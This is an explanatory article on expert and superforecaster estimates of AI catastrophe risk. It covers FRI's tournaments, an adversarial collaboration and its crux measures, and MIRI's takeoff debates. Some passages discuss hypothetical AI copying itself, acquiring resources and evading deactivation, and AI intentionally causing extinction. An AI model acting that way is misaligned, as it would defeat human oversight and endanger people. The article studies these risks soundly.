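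Some surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. But *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the same study, counts even a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so these results are almost no help in comparing AI with an all-out nuclear war.

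### The LEAP forecasts of 2026

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its LEAP panel to estimate the risk of catastrophe, as the tournament had defined it. According to FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the experts gave estimates for two scenarios of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

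| Median expert's chance that AI causes a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Worried and unworried forecasters agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever harm a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

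With rapid progress, the median expert estimated a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. FRI also calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was 67 percent with rapid progress and about 30 percent with slow progress. Taken at face value, the medians imply that hazards other than AI account for about 5 percentage points with rapid progress (15 − 10) and 4.7 with slow progress (2 ÷ 0.3 − 2). Medians of separate questions may not combine this way, but the result suggests that the experts expect rapid progress to increase AI risk without much changing the risk from other hazards.

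The 23 percent for rapid progress in *Introducing LEAP* is a predicted share of votes, so it would be a mistake to use it to average the 2 and 10 percent. Even the 10 percent, which assumes rapid progress, is below the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. AI has advanced enormously since then, so the most likely explanation is that the two groups of experts differ. About 42 percent of the 2022 tournament's experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that gives existential risk high priority.

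The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters and 35 percent among the public. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters saw a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2031 and a 50 percent chance by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. In 2022, superforecasters thought extinction was far less likely than experts did, but their slightly higher estimate for this smaller disaster shows that they are evidently not complacent about AI in general.

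Experts and superforecasters gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released both models, but it shows that a government was willing to act before a disaster.

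Two other forecasts concern harms well short of catastrophe. The median expert gave about a 25 percent chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040, and a 5 percent chance that at least three would. Forecasters who expected this thought AI would make surveillance and censorship easier. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert expected them to reach $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress.

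### What each estimate rests on

The experts and superforecasters nearly agreed about asteroids and other natural hazards. In an interview presented by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, FRI's research director Ezra Karger concludes from this that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. Scientists have evidence of asteroid impacts over millions of years, so both groups could start from the same rate.

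Climate forecasts rest on physics and measurement, so Ord could say what had changed his mind. He divides the problem into how much carbon people emit, how much warming it produces and how much damage the warming does. All the progress he describes is in the first two steps. Whether extreme warming could permanently ruin civilisation depends on the third, which researchers cannot estimate from climate models alone.

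Forecasters have a long but disputed historical record of pandemics to draw on. The tournament's teams most often estimated that the historical chance of a pathogen killing more than 1 percent of humanity within five years was 0.3 to 0.35 percent per year, which implies a 20 to 24 percent chance of another such pandemic by 2100. Most gave lower forecasts because antibiotics, vaccines and disease surveillance have improved since the worst epidemics. Covid, which Ord says may have killed more than 25 million people, or about 0.3 percent of humanity, falls below the 1 percent threshold.

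Engineered pandemics have almost no historical record. Japan's bioweapons attack on China in the Second World War is the only one by a state in the twentieth century known to have killed at least 1,000 people. Forecasters disagreed about how hard it is to make a pathogen that is both lethal and contagious enough, and about why a government would want a weapon it could not confine to a target.

Nuclear war has not caused a catastrophe, by FRI's definition, in about 80 years. Some forecasters used the "rule of three", which says that if something has not happened in *n* years, its yearly rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. After 77 years, the maximum is 3.9 percent per year, and a rate that high would mean a 95 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate of 4 percent by 2100 works out at about 0.05 percent per year, so most of their confidence must come from something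 other than the lack of a catastrophe so far, such as trust in deterrence.

Near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis are also hard to turn into a probability of war. Forecasters had to decide which incidents to include and how close each one came to war, and governments may have kept others secret. To estimate the chance that a war would cause extinction, forecasters had to rely mainly on models of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight. Some thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

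Estimates of nuclear risk are unstable even for smaller events. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), 110 nuclear experts gave a median 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045, and 41 superforecasters gave 1 percent. In 2022, superforecasters had given a higher chance, 1.83 percent, that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, which would take about 80 times as many deaths. The extra five years can explain only part of the higher estimate.

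Nuclear specialists can at least connect their forecasts to observable events. In the same survey, participants thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and experts thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. Experts also expected that six policies together, including secure communications between leaders and reviews to prevent accidental launches, would halve the risk.

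AI has no comparable history of catastrophes or near misses, so forecasters extrapolate from current systems to much more capable ones. But more historical evidence has not reliably brought forecasters closer to agreement. The experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI, seven times for nuclear weapons and 84 times for pathogens. People survived the wars and epidemics in the historical record, so forecasters have to go well beyond that record to estimate the risk of extinction from any of these three hazards.

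### One catastrophe, two causes

Tournament participants named bioweapons and nuclear weapons among the ways AI might kill people. If an AI launched nuclear missiles that killed a tenth of humanity, the event would count under both AI and nuclear weapons. Adding the two risks together would then count it twice:

P(AI or nuclear) = P(AI) + P(nuclear) − P(both)

FRI avoided this problem by asking about the total separately. The superforecasters' figures for the named hazards add up to about 8 percent for catastrophe, slightly less than their total of 9.05 percent. For extinction, they add up to 0.47 percent, less than half the total of 1 percent. So double counting has not visibly inflated the totals. The superforecasters may have attributed a large share of the extinction risk to unnamed causes, or their answers to separate questions may be inconsistent.

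In the biorisk results, the experts gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters for deaths from pathogens, but similar estimates for the particular routes FRI asked about, such as laboratory escapes and attacks by states or terrorists. Overlap with AI risk could help explain this. Williams suggests that some experts may have been thinking of a route FRI did not ask about, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. If so, part of their 1.01 percent estimate is for a risk from AI.

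AI can also increase other risks without causing the disaster itself. Ord worries that language models could teach more people to make dangerous pathogens. Few people would want to cause a pandemic, but as more people become able to, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to. Members of the LEAP panel disagreed about how to classify such cases. Those who gave AI a large share of the total risk argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, while others treated war and disease as large risks in their own right. Two experts could therefore agree about what will happen and still give AI different shares of the risk.

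The classification matters less for some defences. Ord recommends looking for unfamiliar DNA in waste water and cleaning indoor air with filters or ultraviolet light. Both would help against a dangerous pathogen, whether a person or an AI had designed it.

AI might also reduce the other risks. McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence could prevent asteroid strikes and other disasters, so delaying it would leave people exposed to them for longer. He guesses that each year of delay would lower AI risk by about one percentage point by giving researchers more time. If Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics is spread evenly over the century, a year of delay adds only about 0.03 points of pandemic risk. Delay looks much safer on these figures, but the choice would be close if alignment research reduced AI risk only a thirtieth as fast as McAleese guesses.

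### Are the numbers too high?

David Thorstad, who has also criticised theorems about instrumental convergence, argues in his essay series "Exaggerating the risks" that existential risks are much lower than many leading effective altruists believe. He began with Ord's climate estimate and later turned to pandemics. After a popular comment criticised him for saying that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for pandemics, Thorstad repeated the claim and said he considered it uncontroversial.

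The published estimates partly support him. Ord's is the highest of the six estimates of biological risk that Williams lists. The tournament's biorisk experts gave a figure about a third of Ord's, and the superforecasters gave one less than a two-hundredth of it. But Ord was estimating a broader outcome than extinction over a slightly longer period, and the experts' figure is close to the edge of his margin of error. There were also only seven of these experts, and FRI had recruited some of them through existential risk organisations, so their answers can't show what most experts think.

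Fodor's *Critical review of The Precipice* similarly disputes Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, the two that make this century look exceptional. Hadshar lists Fodor's estimate of extinction from AI by 2120 as 0.0005 percent, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's figure for existential catastrophe from AI.

Thorstad (2022) argues separately, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, that high estimates of the risk, if right, tend to weaken the case for reducing it. In a simple example, if the risk were 1 in 6 every century, humanity could expect to survive five more centuries on average, and removing this century's risk would raise that to six. If the risk were 1 in 1,000 every century, removing this century's risk would raise the average from 999 to 1,000. The gain is one century in both cases, so the higher risk does not make removing it more valuable.

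The result changes if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 1 in 6 this century and 1 in 10,000 in every later one, removing this century's risk would add about 1,700 centuries to humanity's future on average. Ord hopes for a future like this, in which institutions keep the risk low, and calls it "existential security". This part of the dispute depends mainly on whether such a future is realistic.

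Even very small risks add up over such periods. *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, a reply to another of Thorstad's papers, illustrates his point with a risk of 0.001 percent per thousand years, which would leave humanity about a 0.005 percent chance of lasting a billion years. One reader of the online version of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* used similar arithmetic to object to his model. A risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, which Thorstad treats as low, gives practically no chance of surviving ten billion years. The reader found that absurd, and thought the model assumed too much about the cost of reducing the risk further. Thorstad's argument is about how much good it does to reduce the risk, so someone could accept it completely and still think that AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

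The blogger titotal gives a statistical reason to doubt the estimate for whichever hazard ranks first. Suppose three hazards are equally dangerous, and each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. In seven cases out of eight, at least one estimate will be too high, and an overestimated hazard will top the list. This effect, called the "optimizer's curse", is worst where estimates are least certain. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal cites AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years, which range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

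*Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high* (titotal, 2026) describes a simulation in which the median overestimate was a factor of 50,000. Dividing Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI by that factor would leave 1 in 500,000. The blogger says that the true factor could be orders of magnitude higher or lower and that the article is not rigorous science. The factor depends on how large one assumes the errors in the estimates to be, so the simulation can't establish that AI risk is tiny. But it does give a good reason to trust AI's place at the top of Ord's list less than one would if his estimates were equally certain.

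In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease. If they are generally pessimistic and overestimate every hazard by the same factor, correcting the error would lower all their figures without changing how AI compares with the other hazards. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the experts' extra pessimism was greatest for long-run threats from AI, so general pessimism can't fully explain their AI estimates.

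## Does structured discussion bring the two sides closer?

Most arguments about AI risk take place between people who chose their own opponents and topics. In two more controlled exercises, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited people with opposing views, paid them to argue, and recorded their probability estimates before and after. Neither exercise brought the two sides much closer.

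### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage FRI combined the two kinds of team, and in the fourth each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also had to explain their reasoning, and Karger estimated in the interview presented by Rodriguez and Harris that they wrote more than five million words.

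FRI offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that helped others forecast accurately. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the long-range questions needed another method. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* describes one, "reciprocal scoring", in which forecasters predict each other's answers. This method rewards forecasters for understanding what others think, but they can score well without changing their own minds.

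After four months of discussion, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups' expectations about what AI would be able to do were much closer. The experts' median date for advanced AI was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. The experts expected AI to have written three New York Times bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050.

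The two groups disagreed more about what such abilities would do to the world. The experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent. Karger thinks this helps explain the disagreement about risk. Someone who expects people to adopt AI gradually and under regulation will expect neither explosive growth nor a sudden catastrophe.

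Karger and colleagues suggest that participants mostly looked for evidence that supported what they already believed, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. Both findings fit this explanation, but the extreme long-range forecasts could also come from a belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable.

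Critics blamed the quality of the discussion. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had never really encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. One participant said discussion had tailed off during the tournament, and another had noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. FRI designed its next study partly to test these criticisms.

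### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

The second exercise was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and find evidence that would change their minds. FRI ran it for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance above 10 percent.

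FRI asked the sceptics to begin by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky and other material on AI risk. Most of them also attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and the British research agency ARIA. Everyone could argue on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. They had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

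FRI defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that kept either the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not necessarily count.

| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
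|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The two groups' medians moved slightly closer, but the sceptics did not clearly become more worried as a group, because their mean fell. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one raised an estimate only to correct a typing error. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them.

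Much of the change in estimates had little to do with the discussion. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said it was because governments and the public had started taking AI risk seriously. Another had learned more about how often other species went extinct after humans arrived. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover, which is not necessarily a more hopeful view.

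FRI also asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median answer was 32 percent in the concerned group and 1 percent among the sceptics. Disagreement about whether a few people would survive in remote places therefore explains only a small part of the gap between the groups.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement. The first was the critics' suggestion that the two sides had not engaged properly with each other's arguments. At the end of the project, they asked participants for the three best arguments on each side.

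The concerned participants could explain why extinction would require many things to go wrong, why killing everyone would be hard, and why sceptics distrust theoretical arguments. The sceptics could explain why alignment might be difficult, why AIs with different goals might all seek power, and why companies might be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" against the critics' explanation.

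A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had missed one argument on the concerned group's list, that *survival* also requires many things to go right. This may matter because an estimate can depend greatly on which outcome is assumed to need a long chain of events, as it did for Carlsmith and Soares. But the report quotes only one concerned participant making the argument in that survey, so the sceptics may have chosen three that were more common.

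The study tested Alexander's criticism fairly well. The sceptics had plenty of time to learn the case for AI risk and still found it unconvincing. The study was a weaker test of whether long exposure to good counterarguments would change AI safety researchers' minds, because they spent less than half as much time on the project as the sceptics and FRI gave them no comparable course of sceptical reading. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement, but nobody has tried it.

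Changing an opponent's mind is difficult in other fields too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 percent of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that beliefs had changed, 24 percent reported no change, and 41 percent said it was complicated. Some had been able to run studies that showed when each side's theory worked, but nobody can run a comparable experiment on human extinction.

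### How to measure a crux

Another possibility was that the groups disagreed about what would happen by 2030. If so, finding the right crux could show which events would bring their views closer. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of four. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe that their answers implied if the event did not happen.

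Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent. She gives a 35 percent chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28 percent. If it does not, she must lower it to 15.7 percent, because her two possible estimates have to average 20 when weighted by their probabilities:

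0.35 × 28 + 0.65 × 15.7 ≈ 20

The "value of information" measures how much she expects the answer to change her estimate. In percentage points, she has a 35 percent chance of moving up by 8 and a 65 percent chance of moving down by 4.3, so the average movement is 5.6 points. FRI used a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities. If *p* is her old estimate and *q* her new one, the information gained from an answer is

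*q* log(*q* ÷ *p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*))

With base-10 logarithms, this is about 0.0080 if AI copies itself and 0.0027 if it does not, which gives a probability-weighted average of 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice, so her crux is worth only about 2 percent as much. The crux would still have ranked among the concerned group's best questions.

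A second measure, the "value of discrimination", shows whether the answer to a question would bring two people's views closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of two real participants, aliased Blake and Yael. The question was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory.

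| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that METR finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

FRI combined the two sides' probabilities for the METR finding into 22.2 percent. Weighting the gap under each outcome by its probability gives an expected gap of 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, which is one point (4.6 percent) less than now. On FRI's logarithmic scale the reduction is 5.35 percent, which the report converts into 1.2 points. The METR question was still the best one FRI found for reducing disagreement. Its ten-minute and one-hour versions together were the strongest for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

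The expected reduction in the gap depends on whose probability of the finding is used. At Blake's 15 percent, the gap should shrink from 22.7 points to 20.9. At Yael's 31.5 percent, it should stay at 22.7, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to change their mind in a particular direction. Blake thinks the finding is less likely, so Blake can expect Yael to become less worried as 2030 passes without it.

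A much better crux is possible in principle. Suppose two people agree that catastrophe is 90 percent likely if AI transforms the economy by 2030, and less than 1 percent likely otherwise. If one gives that transformation a 1 percent chance and the other 44 percent, their overall estimates of catastrophe are about 1 and 40 percent. Finding out whether the transformation happens would remove almost all of their disagreement. FRI's participants did not agree in this way on what any of the events would imply about the risk.

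### What would change their minds by 2030?

The median sceptic gave a 1 percent chance that METR would find the dangerous abilities, while the median in the concerned group was 25 percent. If METR did find them, the median sceptic would raise the estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1 percent. Some in the concerned group thought the finding would be bad news because powerful AI would arrive sooner, while others thought it would be good news because it would mean that the tests worked and governments had time to respond.

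Many popular topics of debate had little effect on people's risk estimates. The median person in each group would not change their estimate if AI helped US economic growth average 4 percent a year, or if the government required tests before release. The sceptics gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave 10 percent. AI's mathematical results in 2026 make this look likely, but the sceptics' median risk estimate if it happened was only 0.12 percent.

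Very fast economic growth mattered more, but participants disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk. The concerned group gave a 43 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year by 2070, and the sceptics gave 2 percent. Across both groups, ten people said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought the growth would show that people could control powerful AI, while others thought that AI this useful would also be dangerous.

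Each group would learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25 to 6 percent if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Soares, halved their estimates by 2030. The median sceptic's estimate would not change. The sceptics would raise their estimate to 1 percent if superforecasters came to estimate the risk of extinction from AI at 5 percent or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly reasoned that people they trusted would change their minds only after seeing good evidence.

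These results are weak evidence that no good crux exists. FRI asked about one event at a time, and several surprises together could have a much larger effect. Also, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't, without being inconsistent, see more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent, however good the question.

The participants may also have been poor judges of what would change their minds. The concerned group forecast the chance of catastrophe if AI killed increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Their median estimate was 37 percent when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17 percent when they spent an hour on a version of it. Participants often expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because governments had begun to take notice.

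### The next thousand years

The groups' long-range expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. They also gave similar chances of a bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, but differed widely on when one might happen.

| When AI causes a bad outcome | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
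|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40 percent instead of 30, because each is the median of a separate set of answers.

The same difference in timing appears in the groups' median dates for AI displacing humans, which were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three sceptics answered "never". The sceptics thought that people might still be essential for the last few percent of tasks, that robots would develop more slowly than software, and that AI might run short of useful training data. They gave a median 20 percent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, compared with the concerned group's 4 percent.

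The groups may disagree about which dangers are realistic as well as about timing, despite their near-agreement over a thousand years. The bad outcomes they considered included extinction, but also AI halving the human population or making life so much worse that people rated theirs below 4 out of 10 on average. The sceptics' median probability of a large fall in wellbeing by 2100 through human misuse of AI was 4 percent, higher than the concerned group's 2 percent. But the concerned group gave a 12 percent probability to AI *intentionally* causing extinction by then, while the sceptics gave 0.02 percent.

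Many sceptics still considered the risk unacceptable. One of the 11 wrote in a discussion on Astral Codex Ten that the group broadly agreed even a 0.1 to 1 percent risk was "frighteningly high". Another told FRI that a 1 percent chance of AI killing 60 percent of humanity should prompt the same policy response as a 25 percent chance.

### Different ideas of good evidence

The last possibility was that the groups disagreed about how to predict the future in general. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that complicated theories rarely predict events well. The concerned group started from the fact that species such as the large mammals on most continents often died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would go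 extinct, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside much smarter AI.

The evidence for this explanation depends more on interpretation than the evidence about cruxes, because most of it comes from FRI's reading of what participants wrote. One reader of FRI's summary pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects or only on AI. Another suggested that the group has to use such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why history is a poor guide. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about AI debates on the Lex Fridman Podcast, traces disputes over existential risk to different beliefs about cause and effect rather than different moral values, so shared values would not be enough to settle them.

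A reader also argued that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to justify a high estimate. The reader suggested that the concerned group may find it harder to change their minds because their beliefs make them some of the most important people in history. This personal motive is speculation. The point about forecasting records is stronger, but most of those records come from short-range questions about politics and economics, so its strength depends on how well superforecasters predict AI.

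### Who predicted AI progress better?

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. According to its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The first three rows of the table show the average probability each group had given to the scores AI actually achieved on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

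| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. For example, the superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that existing trends would continue.

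FRI then checked whether forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions correlated with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so a good short-range record gives little reason to prefer either side's view of extinction risk.

The AI results are still some reason to raise the sceptics' low estimates for 2100, because those estimates rest partly on the belief that really dangerous AI is far away, and progress has been unexpectedly fast. But all four results came from rapid progress in language models, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. They are also little evidence of whether a capable AI would want to harm people. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1 percent chance and the experts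 9 percent.

### Who chose the participants?

Open Philanthropy paid for the adversarial collaboration, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants and some of what the sceptics read. This could have affected which arguments the sceptics heard. But Open Philanthropy had good reason to choose people who could argue well for taking AI risk seriously, so its involvement probably doesn't explain why the sceptics didn't become more worried.

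The choice of sceptics is a bigger limitation. FRI picked people who had given very low estimates, so they don't represent all superforecasters. Someone quoted on Astral Codex Ten knew at least ten superforecasters who were very concerned about AI. Only two of the sceptics were domain experts, so the study can't show what would happen if AI safety researchers spent eight weeks with machine-learning researchers who reject their arguments on technical grounds.

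Choosing people from opposite ends of the debate also makes a large final gap more likely. It is a sensible way to study why people disagree, but it can't show how persuadable undecided people are, because the study left them out. With only 11 people in each group, most cruxes were too close in value to rank reliably.

### Why not take the average?

If neither side can persuade the other, a reader might hope to settle on a number in between. The ordinary average of the final medians, 0.12 and 20 percent, is about 10 percent. Another common method is to convert each probability into odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not) and take their geometric mean:

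√[(0.0012 ÷ 0.9988) × (0.20 ÷ 0.80)] ≈ 0.0173

Converting these odds back into a probability gives only 1.7 percent. FRI used the same method to combine Blake's and Yael's probabilities for the METR finding.

Very low estimates affect the geometric method much more than the ordinary average. If the sceptics lowered their estimate a hundredfold, to 0.0012 percent, the ordinary average would still be about 10 percent, but the geometric method would give 0.17 percent. The ordinary average makes sense for someone who thinks one group has the right probability but has no idea which. The geometric method makes more sense for someone who thinks both groups are wrong by a similar factor, in opposite directions.

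Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions because individual errors partly cancelled out. In the adversarial collaboration, the median of all 22 final estimates must be 2.2 percent, halfway between the highest estimate from a sceptic (2 percent) and the lowest from a concerned participant (2.4 percent). But that figure depends on FRI having invited equal numbers from each side, and almost nobody in the study gave an estimate close to it.

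## What has the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated with other AI safety researchers?

MIRI's debates have been less structured than the Forecasting Research Institute's exercises, in which the organisers chose the participants and set the questions. MIRI's researchers argue mostly with people they already know, sometimes for months, and publish the text afterwards. They go into more technical detail than the tournament teams did, but they rarely finish with numerical estimates, so it is harder to tell whose views changed.

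### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

Yudkowsky's first long debate about takeoff was with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought one small project might build an AI that improved itself so quickly that the rest of the world could not catch up. Hanson expected many groups to make small improvements and trade them, which would speed up the whole economy together.

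They also disagreed about how general AI would be. Hanson expected developers to need separate systems, or a great deal of separate knowledge, for each kind of task. Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain has a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet people can design cars.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other. Yudkowsky returned to their debate in the 2021 conversation *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty*, where he said that reality had turned out more extreme than he had argued. The language model GPT-3 had a simpler design than he had thought necessary and could do a wider range of things. He has a good case on generality, but language models came from large companies that spent more each year on a method their rivals also knew. That is closer to what Hanson expected than to a small project getting far ahead on its own.

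### The 2021 conversations

MIRI's most substantial exchange with other safety researchers took place on the chat service Discord between September and November 2021. MIRI published the logs almost unedited as the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations". Yudkowsky did most of the arguing for MIRI, and Soares moderated and often joined in. His main opponents were Richard Ngo of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, who had recently left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center. Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy also took part, as did Carl Shulman, Jaan Tallinn and Beth Barnes, who later founded METR.

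Everyone in this group took the risk of AI catastrophe seriously. They argued about whether catastrophe was likely or nearly certain, so the logs contain few arguments against the view that the risk is negligible.

Yudkowsky asked readers not to describe any point in the logs as his "main" argument, because he chose his replies to suit each person's doubts. That makes it harder to tell which arguments his view depends on. Shah asked him which argument, if refuted, would change his overall conclusion, and the published log contains no direct answer.

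### Christiano on the speed of takeoff

In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano argued that AI would transform the economy before it could overpower humanity. He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one and make money from it. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, several times the normal rate.

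Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about the essay in September 2021. Yudkowsky expected economic growth to stay at around 5 percent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He agreed that weaker systems would come first, but argued that a system with 95 percent of the technology could have less than 10 percent of the effect. He compared this to chimpanzees, which have most of the machinery of the human brain but can't build a spacecraft that gets a tenth of the way to the Moon.

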